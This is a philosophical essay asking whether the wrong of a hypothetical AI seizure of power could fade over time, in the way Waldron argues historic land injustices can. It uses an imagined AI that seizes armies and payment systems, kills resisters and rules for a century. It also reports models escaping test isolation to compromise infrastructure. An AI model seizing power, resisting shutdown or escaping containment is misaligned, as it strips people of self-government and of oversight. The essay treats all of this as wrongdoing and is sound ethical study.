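# Can the wrong of an AI takeover fade? Jeremy Waldron's supersession thesis and its critics

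## What a wrongful AI takeover would be, and what it would mean for the wrong to fade

Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political theorist from New Zealand, proposed the supersession thesis in 1992. It holds that a situation created by injustice can later become just, or at least stop being unjust, because circumstances have changed. His main example was land that European settlers wrongfully took from the Maori, where a great many people who had no part in the taking now live. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, summarizes the thesis as the claim that the demands of justice in the present can "in some sense override" the demands that arise from a historical injustice.

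The thesis bears on more than land, since many states began in conquest or something close to it. It would also bear on any future regime with a bad beginning, including rule by an artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI system seizes power that nobody gave it, governs decently, and is still governing when everyone it overthrew has died. Does the wrong still count against it? The people then alive may have as little reason to undo the seizure as the English now have to undo the Norman Conquest. Or perhaps the AI has earned no right to rule merely by outliving its victims.

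Nobody appears to have published a work that applies Waldron's thesis to an AI takeover. Philosophers have extended the supersession debate from land to sovereignty, treaties and group identity, but apparently no further. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), one of the closest works on AI, concerns the authority of the algorithmic systems that companies and public agencies run today. Any conclusion about an AI ruler therefore has to be inferred from arguments about colonised land and the states established on it. Someone could accept those arguments without accepting the inference.

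### What counts as a takeover

This report follows *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) in defining an AI takeover as an event in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. By power, Bales means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or a widely useful technology. He distinguishes takeover from two other ways AI might disempower people. A group of humans could use AI systems to seize power for themselves, or people could slowly lose control of a world that AI had made too complicated for them to understand or steer.

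Both of these could be very bad, and one of them could be worse than an AI takeover. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares human and AI takeovers by the values of whoever ends up in charge. AI systems might on average have better values than people, by human standards, but the ones that seized power might have worse values. This is because values could vary more widely among AI systems, and the systems that seize power come from the bad end of the range.

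A more important difference for whether the wrong can fade is that an AI system, unlike a human usurper, need not die. A human usurper's heirs inherit a throne they did not steal, and much of the reluctance to reopen old conquests comes from the thought that the present holders are innocent. After an AI takeover, the ruler in a hundred years' time may be the same agent that seized power, which hardly ever happens in the historical cases. If humans instead lose influence slowly, the loss has no date and perhaps no culprit, and people may have agreed to many of the steps, so it is hard to say which wrong is supposed to fade.

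Bales shows that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing out. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer, for example, gets rich while other people get healthier. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Even this need not disempower anyone. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their good. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, resources and technology. That argument is about power-to, so it needs a further step to show that humans would be disempowered.

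Bales describes two routes to an AI takeover. An AI system might seek power over humans, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down. Or it might use up resources that humans need, with no interest in commanding anybody. He thinks the damage in both cases depends largely on whether the system's goals are "broadly-scoped", meaning that they cover long stretches of time and large scales. A system that wants as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for the whole of civilisation, while one that aims only to advise on a single stock trade in the next minute would have little. Seeking power over humans also makes sense only if force works better than trade as a way of getting their labour and preventing their resistance. And the system's abilities have to fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to rule people but not so strong that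 it has nothing to gain from their work and nothing to fear from their anger.

On his account, the disempowerment can take three forms. *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power-over. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, which requires food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It would be complete if no human-centred process, whether a world parliament or one man's whims, determined society's direction.

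Bales does not claim that any of this is likely. He calls the existing arguments for the most radical outcomes speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. He also leaves mostly open whether disempowerment would always be bad, noting that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. The term *wrongful AI takeover* partly addresses this question. It means an AI system's seizure of governing power without authorization from those it then rules. An AI that toppled the cruel dictator might do him no injustice, but its seizure of power over his subjects would still be wrongful in this sense if they never authorized it to rule them.

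No AI takeover has happened, but the question is less remote than it was a few years ago. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of the company's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during a cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but they did not govern anyone. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Even that would not in itself be a takeover, because such a system might still not rule anyone.

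### The example case

Arguments about fading wrongs fail when the facts change from one step to the next, so it helps to use one imagined case throughout.

In year 0 an AI system takes control of armed forces, payments and communications without authorization. It dissolves the existing governments and kills 10,000 people who resist. After that it governs well by ordinary measures, and people are safe, healthy and reasonably prosperous. By year 60 the supply of food, power and medicine depends on it. In year 100 the same system still rules. Everyone who was an adult in year 0 has died, though some people may remember the seizure from childhood.

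The example assumes good government because bad government would make the question too easy. If the AI starved people in year 100, they could complain about that without looking back to the seizure. Under decent rule, the main thing left to object to is the regime's origin, along with the fact that nobody chose it. The dependence in year 60 is the kind of changed circumstance that might count against putting things back as they were, since abruptly ending the AI's rule could by then kill far more people than the seizure did. That dependence also arose under the AI's own management. By year 100 the generations have turned over, so the people who might demand their government back never had it.

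The 10,000 dead need separate treatment. The seizure took political power from everybody and killed a small number of people. A change in circumstances that altered the wrong of taking power might not alter the wrong of the killings.

Bales supposes that the AI's goals include no concern for human flourishing, but this AI produces a good deal of flourishing, for whatever reason, so incapacitation is mostly absent in year 100. Disenfranchisement is close to total, because the AI, rather than humans, makes the decisions that shape civilisation. Whether there is also domination depends on the test, and Bales takes two possible tests from Allen. On the first, power over people isn't domination if it benefits them, so the subjects in year 100 may not be dominated at all. On the second, the ruler must exercise the power *for* their benefit, so the answer depends on why the AI governs well. A system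 that keeps humans healthy merely because healthy humans cause less trouble would fail. Bales prefers the stricter view that benefits can outweigh the harm of domination but don't remove it. On a still stricter view, which he traces to Philip Pettit, the mere ability to control people illegitimately is enough for domination, even if it is never used. The AI plausibly has that ability in every year from 0 to 100.

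### Four questions about one seizure

"Has the wrong faded?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

1. Was the seizure wrong?
2. Is the present situation unjust?
3. Does the ruler have legitimacy, that is, the moral right to rule?
4. What does the ruler, or anyone else, still owe because of the wrong?

The wrongness of the seizure doesn't fade. If killing 10,000 people and dissolving their governments was wrong in year 0, it is still true in year 100 that it was wrong, however good the administration has been in between. The supersession thesis is consistent with this, because it concerns the situation that the wrong produced.

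We have to ask whether that situation is unjust at a particular time. In year 1, the people who lost their votes, offices and institutions to the AI are alive and want them back. By year 100, almost everyone alive was born under the AI and needs what it supplies. One can think the arrangement plainly unjust in year 1 and be much less sure about year 100, although the same ruler holds the same powers.

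In a footnote, Bales imagines a society in which humans and AI systems live intermingled and the AI systems hold most of the control. He suggests that the disenfranchisement of humans there might be just, if the AI systems had moral status and had more influence because there were more of them. But it wouldn't follow that people still deciding whether to create the systems should regard this outcome as desirable. Bales isn't discussing supersession, and his imagined society need not have begun with a crime. But his distinction between judging a step in advance and judging the society that exists after it also applies to a takeover, so expecting the people of year 100 to have no complaint isn't a reason to permit the takeover in year 0.

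A ruler can govern well and still lack legitimacy, meaning the right to govern. Legitimacy in this sense also differs from acceptance, though social scientists often use the word that way. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, for instance, adopts a sociological framework in which people's recognition of an authority depends on whether its decisions appear reasoned, authored and answerable. Today's algorithmic systems have trouble meeting that standard. They can't always give comprehensible reasons, private companies set rules for public speech without any recognised authority to do so, and agencies that automate their decisions may weaken citizens' chance of appeal. The AI in the example could plausibly fix much of this. It could publish its reasons and hear appeals, and by year 100 nearly everyone might recognise it as the government. Whether it has a moral right to govern would remain an open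 question, especially since it has controlled communications for the whole lifetime of almost everyone who now approves of it.

Someone who says the wrong has faded might mean that the present situation is no longer unjust, that the ruler has gained a right to rule, or that nobody owes anything for what happened in year 0. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that in year 100 the AI held a free and fair vote and won it. The vote might greatly strengthen its right to rule from then on without settling any of what it owed for the dead.

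### What someone might owe

*Repair* covers everything that a past wrong makes due, and it has several parts that ordinary talk of "making amends" tends to blur.

Restitution gives back what someone wrongly took, as when stolen land returns to its owner. In the example, the AI unjustly took governing authority, so restitution would mean *reversion*, the return of that authority to those it was taken from.

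Compensation makes up for a loss or a wrong with payment or some equivalent, so it remains possible when what was lost cannot be returned. The families of the 10,000 could receive compensation even though no one can bring back the dead.

To apologise is to acknowledge to the people concerned that an act was wrong and to accept responsibility for it. An apology doesn't transfer property or power. The apologiser must also be in a position to take responsibility for the act, and it is unclear whether a machine that did wrong could be.

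Repair may also call for changed relations between the parties, for instance a lasting share in decisions for people who had none. These forms of repair need to be kept distinct because a change in circumstances may defeat the claim to one but not to another. For example, abruptly returning government to humans in year 100 might cut off the food supply, but that risk would be no reason to withhold an apology.

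## Waldron's argument of 1992: how changed circumstances can end an injustice

Waldron was arguing against the natural thought that a stolen thing still belongs to its owner, or to the owner's heirs, until they get it back or give it up. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, built a theory of justice on much the same thought in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

According to Nozick, whether people's holdings are just depends on how they came to have them. Someone can acquire a thing that nobody owns, as long as this doesn't leave others worse off, or get it through a sale or gift from a person who was entitled to it. If every step in a holding's history was one of these, the holding is just, however unequal the result.

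A good deal of history is theft and conquest, so Nozick added a principle of rectification. To apply it, we find out which injustices occurred, estimate what people would now hold without them, and move actual holdings towards that estimate. He realised that the information would often be missing, and suggested using rough rules of thumb in those cases.

Under Nozick's theory, the AI in the example has no title to the armed forces, payment systems and communications it seized. They already belonged to others, and nobody entitled to them handed them over. Governing well doesn't create a title either, so the AI is no more entitled to them in year 100 than it was in year 1. Most of the original equipment will have worn out by then, but the AI built the replacements with what it had taken.

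Waldron challenged this way of thinking in *Superseding Historic Injustice*, an article in *Ethics*, and in a companion chapter, *Historic Injustice* (1992). The legal scholar Douglas Sanderson, a critic of Waldron, counts three arguments in his work in an abstract that appears in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011). The counterfactual argument is that nobody can know what would have happened without the injustice. The attachment argument is that entitlements weaken as people rebuild their lives without what they lost. The argument from circumstances is the case for the supersession thesis itself.

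### What the victims would have chosen

Nozick's principle of rectification requires a comparison with a world in which the injustice never happened. But events in that world depend on people's choices, and we don't know what they would have chosen. Teaching notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* illustrate Waldron's point by asking what an enslaved person's estate would be worth today if the slaveholder had paid wages. Some heirs would have made very good financial decisions and others terrible ones, so the estate might now be large or nearly worthless.

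We could get a figure by assuming that everybody would have made economically rational choices, but that wouldn't tell us what the actual victims would have done. Someone who owns land may farm it, but is also free to do something imprudent, such as selling it cheaply to a cousin or gambling it away.

A. John Simmons, an American philosopher in the tradition of John Locke, offers a limited defence of historical theories of property in *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (Simmons 2012, first published in 1995). He thinks we can do better than this because some guesses about what would have happened are safe. We can be confident that Native American tribes would not have given away or sold the land they needed to survive if nobody had used force or fraud against them, because we know how those tribes had chosen before and how vigorous their cultures were. That seems right, and it supports a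 claim to the essential land, but it doesn't tell us what everything else would be worth.

Even with a good estimate of the loss, we still have to decide who should bear it. Notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2021* contrast a stolen bicycle with the stolen wages of slaves. The man who now has the bicycle can hand it back and be no worse off than he would have been without the theft. The wages passed into the wider economy, where innocent people exchanged things of their own for them, so someone innocent will have to take a loss. An AI ruler seems more like the man with the bicycle, since it still holds what it took and is not innocent, but by year 60 everyone also depends on what it took for food.

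In the example case, the comparison has to cover a hundred years. Without the seizure, people might have cured most diseases, fought a nuclear war, or agreed to hand much of government to AI systems. Nobody could say how much richer or poorer the people of year 100 would have been, so the counterfactual argument seriously weakens any attempt to put a price on the resources that the AI seized. It is still safe to say that most of the 10,000 people the AI killed would have lived longer, and that no country would have given away its army for nothing.

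An AI that can run a civilisation might also be very good at working out what would have happened if it hadn't taken over. If it showed convincingly that people would have voted for policies much like its own, that would help to calculate what it owes them. But the seizure took away people's chance to decide for themselves, and an accurate forecast of their decisions doesn't restore it.

The counterfactual argument doesn't address a demand for reversion. Someone who has lost land can say that she isn't asking to be where she would have been, but wants the land back because it is hers now and someone is keeping it from her. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) separates this demand from claims to compensation and from Nozick's rectification. Those claims can concern an injustice that is over, while a demand for reversion assumes that the injustice is still going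 on. To answer it, Waldron has to show that the land is no longer hers.

### Getting used to living without something

Waldron argues that it might have stopped being hers because the reason people have rights to particular things can change over time. *Intergenerational Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on his view owners are entitled to a piece of land because it can be an integral part of their plans, both as individuals and as members of a group. After a long time apart from the land, they may no longer need it to live in their own way, so their entitlement weakens.

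When Waldron restated the argument in 2004, he drew on David Hume's observation that custom "reconciles us to anything we have long enjoy'd" and that we can easily do without things we never had. He also drew on the legal theorist Margaret Radin, who argues that most people have some possessions that feel almost like part of themselves, and that such feelings may properly affect how we settle property disputes. After a dispossession, the new holders grow fond of the land, while the old owners have to put their efforts into supporting themselves some other way. An old owner may still yearn for what he lost, or even organise his life around a campaign to recover it, but Waldron thinks his attachment gradually becomes different from that of someone who uses the thing every day.

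Waldron argues that even a thief's attachment to what he stole should count for something, though this may seem outrageous. Philosophers commonly treat attachment as part of what justifies the claim of a first occupier, who took the land from nobody. If attachment adds something there, he argues, it must also add something when the possessor has dispossessed someone. He admits that his conclusion about the victims may seem harsh, but he doesn't think we can pretend that a long-stolen thing still plays a part in its owner's life.

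Simmons rejects the attachment argument in a later book, *Boundaries of Authority*. According to David Miller, in *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, Simmons holds that people who first work a thing into their projects mark it as theirs, and it stays theirs unless they deliberately abandon it. Others can't acquire it merely by making it central to their own plans. Miller questions this rule because Simmons justifies ownership by people's use of things in their projects, and Miller finds it odd that use should be necessary to acquire a thing but not to keep it. Miller thinks that without some further reason, the rule is a mere convention, like the one that lets the first person to put a towel on a sun lounger keep it all day.

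Miller's objection is strong when the owner has simply lost interest, but much weaker when the owner stopped using the thing because somebody took it by force. A family evicted by soldiers doesn't farm its old fields, but that doesn't mean it has given them up. Waldron can reply that the fields play no part in the family's life either way. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that the family's claim depends on their playing such a part, just as nobody thinks a stolen painting belongs to the thief once the owner has hung something else in its place.

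For most of the resources in the example, though, the attachment argument works quite well. Few people feel that a payments network is part of themselves. By year 100 people have built their lives around the AI's systems, and hardly anyone misses the banks and telephone companies of year 0. It would be weak to demand those particular things because they matter to somebody's life.

It is less clear that the AI gains the attachment the old owners lose. If attachment means affection, we would have to know whether the AI feels any. If it only means organising one's plans around a thing, the AI could become attached within a week of the seizure, which suggests that this standard is too easy to meet.

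Self-government is a harder case. The people of year 100 never had it, so if Hume is right about custom, they should miss it very little, and they may be fond of the administration they grew up under. If attachment to self-government is just a feeling about something familiar, it fades as attachment to land does, and perhaps faster, since the descendants of a dispossessed people can still see the land.

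But much of the attachment argument's force comes from the dispossessed having built a life on something else. A family that loses one farm can build a life on another, but people who lose all say in how they are governed can't replace it while the AI decides everything. Prosperity doesn't make up for that loss, just as a generous allowance doesn't make up for never being allowed to run your own affairs. The interest in having a say doesn't depend on memory, either. A woman born in year 70 has to live with the AI's decisions, and she can want a part in making them although she never had one.

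She probably won't want the particular parliaments, borders and offices that existed in year 0. A movement to restore the French Fifth Republic might strike her much as a movement to restore the Holy Roman Empire would strike us. So attachment to the old institutions may fade while the interest in self-government stays just as strong.

This doesn't contradict the supersession thesis. Waldron allows that the victims' descendants may still lack something they are entitled to after the original injustice has been superseded, so long as we can explain and remedy the later injustice without mentioning the original one. A claim to self-government in year 100 could meet that condition. People would have the claim because the AI rules them now, whether or not it once overthrew their great-grandparents. This assumes that people have a right to take part in government, not merely a right to good government.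 Someone who denies that will think little is left of the claim by year 100.

### The waterholes

Waldron makes the argument from circumstances with a story about waterholes, which he told in 1992 and again in 2004. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having lost interest in anything.

Several groups live on a large plain, and each has taken a waterhole for itself. There are enough for every group. Group G may keep group F away from its waterhole, since F has one of its own. Then one year every waterhole in the east dries up except G's. G acquired its waterhole legitimately, but it is no longer entitled to turn F away. It may also have to use the water less casually than before and work out a rationing scheme for everybody in the east.

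Nozick could accept this much. In a similar case of his own, he said that if all the waterholes in a desert dry up except one, the owner of the remaining waterhole may not charge whatever he likes for the water.

In Waldron's second scenario there is again plenty of water at first. But this time members of F come to G's waterhole out of greed and violently force G to share it, while keeping their own to themselves. That is unjust, and F ought to leave. Then the drought comes, and G's waterhole is again the only one left in the east. If F's people had stayed at home, they would now have a right to come and share G's water, as they did in the first scenario. It would be strange if already being there meant that they had to leave. So F's use of the waterhole, which was unjust before the drought, has become part of what justice requires.

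The general form of the argument is as follows:

1. At a time T1, a wrongful act produces a situation S1, in which some people lack resources to which they are entitled. S1 is unjust.
2. Between T1 and a later time T2, circumstances change in ways that affect who is entitled to what.
3. At T2 there is a situation S2 in which nobody, including the victims' descendants, lacks anything to which they are entitled. S2 is not unjust.

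The same people may hold the same things in S2 as in S1. Waldron means that after the drought there is no injustice in F's drinking at the waterhole. He does not mean that S2 is an injustice we must tolerate because it is too late or too expensive to correct. Statutes of limitations often cut off claims for such practical reasons. He says that whether F owes G compensation for barging in earlier is a separate question.

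Waldron thinks anyone who denies that changed circumstances can ever end an injustice must treat entitlement as "utterly impervious" to circumstances. Circumstances plainly affect what people may take for themselves in the first place, since someone may take a waterhole when there are plenty but not when there is only one. So they must also affect what counts as wrongly intruding on someone else's holding, and can therefore affect whether an intruder who is still there is still doing wrong. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why a change in circumstances can make a just situation unjust, as in the first scenario, but never the reverse.

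Waldron's waterhole argument seems right, but its conclusion is limited. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Paul Patton argues that Waldron has shown only that unjustly produced distributions of property *may* become just in certain limited circumstances. Patton adds that it isn't clear that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. A person could therefore accept the waterhole argument and still believe that no actual historical injustice has ended in this way.

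It is also not entirely clear what happens to G's old claim. Harrison retells the story with stranded space explorers, and stipulates that the intruders and their victims end up sharing one bundle of resources at subsistence level, so any transfer back to the victims would threaten the intruders' survival. He then says that supersession occurs when present justice *precludes* what remedying the past would require, which sounds as though the old claim still exists but is outweighed. Waldron's formulation is stronger, because on his view G no longer has any claim to exclude F once the drought has come.

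Suppose the rains return and F's waterhole fills up again. If the drought only blocked G's claim, the claim is now unblocked and F should go home. If the drought extinguished it, we need a new reason for F to leave, though the return of plenty may well be one, since it is also a change in circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes final supersession from *dormant* supersession, which lasts only as long as the changed circumstances do, and full supersession from *partial* supersession, which leaves some of the claims arising from the original wrong in force. In a 2022 reply to critics, Waldron agreed that the extent of supersession is a matter of degree, even if whether any has occurred is a yes-or-no question.

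### Time does no work by itself

Waldron's argument differs from the familiar idea that old wrongs expire, because he holds that the passage of time itself establishes nothing. In his view, even legal rules about long possession rest on things that tend to accompany the passage of time, such as settled expectations and the loss of evidence about the original title. Circumstances can also change quickly, as in his story, where the drought takes a single year. Changes that do come with time may make an injustice worse.

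In New Zealand the relevant changes took generations. The British Crown acquired most of the South Island, some 34 million acres, from the Ngai Tahu for just over £14,750, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. An official tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. But the country's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and most New Zealanders, Maori included, live in cities. New farming and fishing methods have transformed what the land and sea can produce, and millions of people of European descent have nowhere else to go. Waldron finds it incredible that justice would require anything like the same distribution of resources now as when Europeans first arrived. He adds that apologies and at least symbolic payment may be due.

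In *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, a recent reply to Waldron, Lambrecht (2025) says that supersession seems to need quite a lot of time. In the version Lambrecht discusses, the newcomers have lived on the land for several generations and also depend on it for survival. This treats two arguments, one from attachment and one from need, as if they were one. Families take generations to become attached to a place, but people can come to depend on something very quickly. The arguments also apply to different people. Someone who arrived last week and is dying of thirst has a claim based on need but not on attachment, while a rich family on an estate it has held since 1850 may be attached to the land without needing it.

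So in the example case, the passing of a hundred years matters less than it seems to. If people had come to depend on the AI for food and medicine in year 3, Waldron's argument from circumstances would already apply, even though nearly everyone the AI overthrew would still be alive and want their government back. If no such dependence had arisen by year 100, the argument would have to rest on some other change.

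The dependence comes by year 60, and it closely resembles the drought. Demanding that the AI give up everything immediately was just in year 1, but would be unjust in year 60 because of the deaths it would cause. Waldron added a third waterhole scenario in 2004 to deal with changes that the wrongdoer causes, as the AI does here.

But the two cases differ in who is in need. In Waldron's story F did the wrong and F's people will go without water if they have to leave, whereas in the example the AI did the wrong and the human population would go without. A principle that distributes water to people who need it entitles F to share G's water, but not to drive G away from it. Applied to year 60, the principle entitles human beings to food, power and medicine, and requires whoever runs the system not to interrupt the supply. It gives the AI no right to run the system. If human engineers could take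 over gradually without anybody going hungry, the argument from need would provide no reason for the AI to stay in control. The AI may have needs of its own, such as electricity, and they may matter morally, but they would entitle it only to some electricity.

The New Zealand case also differs from the example in who could be harmed by returning the resources. If the Ngai Tahu got back the whole South Island, the losers would include many innocent descendants of settlers, whose interests compete with theirs. An AI takeover leaves no such group. A botched handover would harm the same people who were getting their resources back, so that danger gives no one else a competing claim to the resources. It is mainly a reason to make the handover slow and careful.

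### Shrinking to a fair share

One can agree with Waldron about the drought and still think that G has a special claim to its waterhole, which is roughly Simmons's position. As Miller reports it, Simmons holds that everybody has a right of fair access to land and natural resources. People acquire property in particular things by working them into their projects, but only within their fair share, and "changes in circumstances may change what constitutes a fair share". His example is an island where newcomers arrive and the original inhabitants have to scale back their landholdings. The inhabitants give up the excess but keep a fair share of the same land they have lived on.

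Simmons therefore accepts that justice is sensitive to circumstances but denies that historical rights disappear. On his view, the Ngai Tahu might not have a claim to all 34 million acres today, but they could well have a claim to many of them, and a payment of equal value wouldn't necessarily satisfy that claim. Waldron, by contrast, thinks that people who find themselves living side by side, even as a result of injustice, should share the resources around them as though they were a new community.

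During the drought, the disagreement between Waldron and Simmons makes little practical difference, since F and G must both drink and there is barely enough water. It matters more when there is more water than people strictly need. Waldron's new community could divide the surplus without considering who was there first, whereas Simmons would take from G only what F's fair share requires and leave G the rest.

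The size of a fair share depends on what "fair" means, and Miller complains that Simmons doesn't make this very clear. It could mean an equal share of the earth's resources, which would upset most of the world's existing borders, or enough for a minimally decent life. But if two people live on an island and one grabs most of the good land, Miller doesn't think that having left the other enough is an adequate defence.

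Miller also thinks it matters why the newcomers need more. A country can influence its own population growth, for instance by making contraceptives available, so he doesn't see why it should be able to let its population rise and then demand land from its neighbours. He is more sympathetic to people who have lost their land to rising seas or pollution for which they weren't responsible.

The fair-share view gives the AI little support. After the takeover, human beings' claim to the resources it seized would shrink only if some other claimant were entitled to part of them. The obvious candidate is the AI, if it is the sort of thing that can have a fair share. Even then, adding one claimant to several billion people would reduce the human claim very little.

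But an AI system might be able to copy itself. If a million or a billion copies each had a right to a fair share, human holdings might have to shrink greatly. Miller's objection to demands based on population growth would then apply with more force than it does to any country, because the AI could add to its numbers at will. Even if we count every copy, human beings would still be entitled to a share of what the AI took from them, and in year 100 the AI controls all of it.

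## Whether people born after the wrong inherit a claim

By year 100 the adults whom the AI overthrew are dead, so anyone who presses their claims has to explain how those claims became her own. Ana, for example, was born in year 50. In year 0 the AI killed her grandmother's first husband, one of the 10,000 who resisted. Her grandmother later remarried and had Ana's mother in year 10. The AI has never paid any of the three women anything.

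### Owing one's existence to the wrong

If the AI had not seized power, Ana's grandmother would probably have stayed with her first husband, and neither Ana nor her mother would have been born. We usually say that an event harmed someone if she would have been better off without it. But Ana would not have been better off without the seizure, because she would not have existed. Philosophers call this difficulty the *non-identity problem*, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit made cases like Ana's famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

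The problem doesn't depend on Ana's unusual family history. Who we are seems to depend on which sperm met which egg, and an event that dissolves every government changes whom people meet and when they conceive. Even a couple who would have married anyway would almost certainly have had different children. Lambrecht sets out the resulting objection to redress in steps, which apply to the example as follows:

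1. Someone has a claim to redress for a wrong only if the wrong injured her.
2. An event can't injure someone who would never have existed without it.
3. Nobody conceived well after the seizure would have existed without it.
4. So the seizure injured none of these people, and they have no claim to redress for it.

This doesn't show that the seizure was permissible, or that the people who lived through it had no claim. The few of them still alive in year 100 can still say that it harmed them. The result is rather odd, since a woman of 101 could have a claim while her sister of 98 had none, though both have lived under the AI for all or nearly all of their lives.

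We could try to avoid this problem by defining harm differently. Lukas Meyer, a political philosopher, suggests that an act harms people if it leaves them below the threshold of a minimally good life. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggests that it harms them if it puts them in a bad state, such as pain or early death. Neither definition depends on how the person would have fared without the act. Lambrecht objects that on either definition a simple bicycle theft might not count as an injury. He adds that many descendants of Jews who fled pogroms now live well above any such threshold.

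These definitions help Ana even less, since the AI keeps her safe, healthy and reasonably prosperous. If we raised the threshold so that a good life includes a say in government, she would have a complaint, but she would have the same complaint against any ruler who gave her no say, however that ruler came to power. Lambrecht himself gives up the first step. On his view, an act can wrong someone, and give her a claim, without injuring her.

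The AI might go further and claim that the seizure made Ana better off. *Why the Comparative Utility Argument is a Red Herring* discusses this kind of claim about slavery and the descendants of enslaved people. It separates the claim from the non-identity problem and warns that an answer to one may not answer the other. The AI can't easily use both defences, because if there is nothing to compare Ana's life with, the seizure didn't benefit her either.

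### Unpaid from one generation to the next

Ana could accept all this and complain about a different wrong. George Sher, in *Transgenerational Compensation* (2005), and Bernard Boxill (2003) argue that a wrongdoer who fails to compensate a victim commits a further wrong. That failure can harm a child who already exists.

Boxill imagines two freed slaves, Tom and Beulah, who conceive a daughter, Eulah. The government owes them reparation and doesn't pay, so Eulah probably grows up poor and badly educated. Her existence may depend on slavery, but it can't depend on the government's failure to pay after her conception.

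The AI owed Ana's grandmother compensation from year 0 and still hadn't paid when Ana's mother was born in year 10. Her mother had a poorer childhood as a result, so the AI owed her compensation too. It hadn't paid her by year 50 either, which gives Ana a claim of her own. Each child's claim depends on three premises: the parent has a valid claim, the wrongdoer wrongly fails to meet it after the child's conception, and the child would have been better off if the wrongdoer had met it.

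Nahshon Perez criticises this argument in *On Compensation and Return* (2011). In *Group (Non) Identity and Historical Justice* (2024), David Heyd endorses Perez's point that the non-identity problem can return, because a continuing failure to compensate parents may affect which children they have. If the AI had paid Ana's mother in year 30, she might have moved to another city and had different children.

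That seems right, but it only rules out complaints about failures before Ana's conception. The AI also failed to pay in year 51, and nothing it did then could affect whether Ana came to exist. The chain holds as long as the debt is still unpaid when each child is conceived.

The debt might become quite small, however. Andrew I. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, argues that children can claim only the gains in welfare that the wrongdoer unjustly denied *them*. If Ana's mother would have spent the money on herself, Ana's share is smaller. Sher also accepts that less is due as time passes. He argued in 1981 that wrongdoers needn't answer for every later effect of a wrong, since some effects result from the victims' own choices. Sher (2004) considers how far back compensation should reach, and mentions wrongs ten or twenty generations old. A hundred years is only three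 or four generations, so Ana's claim may not have shrunk much.

The chain works less well for lost power than for unpaid money. Cohen counts losses of welfare, and Ana may have lost little welfare by living under a competent ruler. Supersession raises another difficulty, because each link requires the failure to be wrong at the time. Returning power immediately in year 60 would have killed a great many people, so the AI did no wrong by not attempting it. If the claim to reversion ended then, Ana can complain about ten years of failure, but someone born in year 70 can't complain about any.

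But the AI could have begun a gradual handover in year 60 without endangering anybody, so its failure to do so may have wronged every child born since. People's dependence on the AI in year 60 doesn't affect the claim to compensation, because paying a widow's family would never have put the food supply at risk.

### A debt that can grow but not shrink

In *Inheriting rights to reparation*, Daniel Butt (2013) thinks Sher and Boxill underestimate what the wrongdoer owes. Sher and Boxill ask how the child would have fared if the wrongdoer had paid at one particular time, usually just after her conception. According to Butt, a wrongdoer who refuses to pay goes on wronging the victim at every moment, so the payment could have come at many times.

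Butt gives the example of a gambler to whom a wrongdoer owes compensation. Every year the gambler bets all his money on the number 13 and loses. If the wrongdoer had paid ten years ago, the gambler would have lost that money too, so the refusal may seem to have cost him nothing. Now suppose the gambler asked for the money ten seconds before his first bet and the wrongdoer refused. The gambler lost the bet and asked again ten seconds later. Butt sees no reason to think that losing the bet cancelled the debt, and he can't see why ten years should make more difference than ten seconds.

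An unpaid debt can also grow. A student injured by a hit-and-run driver needs expensive treatment before she can start medical school. The driver doesn't pay in time, so she loses her place and ends up in a worse job. The driver now owes her much more than the cost of the treatment. So on Butt's view the original sum, with interest, is the minimum owed, and any further losses caused by the refusal to pay can add to it.

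Butt gives the example of a woman whose injuries caused her years of pain and who is now dying of something else. She asks the man who injured her for the £10,000 he owes her, so that she can leave it to her daughter. He refuses, and she dies. Butt holds that the man now owes the daughter the £10,000. We can say that the daughter inherited the claim, or that his refusal harmed her by depriving her of the inheritance. We only need to work out who would have inherited the money if he had paid just before the mother's death, not what the mother would have done with it over several decades. The heir will usually be whoever received the rest of her estate.

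This helps Ana a good deal. Suppose her grandmother died in year 55 and left everything to her daughter, who died in year 90 and left everything to Ana. Ana was 40 when she inherited, so the circumstances of her conception don't matter. If the AI owed her grandmother £1 million in year 0, at three per cent interest the debt would be about £19 million by year 100. Paying that sum to each of 10,000 families would take roughly £190 billion. Whoever runs the whole economy could presumably afford it.

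In historical cases we also have to explain why the wrongdoer's heirs should pay. Butt argues that they inherit the debt along with the estate, provided the estate is worth more than the debt. Ana doesn't have to explain this, because the AI that refused her grandmother still exists and can refuse her too.

Butt's argument doesn't let Ana inherit a claim from the first husband for his own killing, though. Just before the AI killed him, it owed him nothing for killing him, so he had no such claim to leave to anybody. Ana's claim comes from her grandmother, who lost a husband. If the AI killed a man with no family or close friends, the argument doesn't identify anyone the AI now has to compensate, although it wronged him as badly as anyone could.

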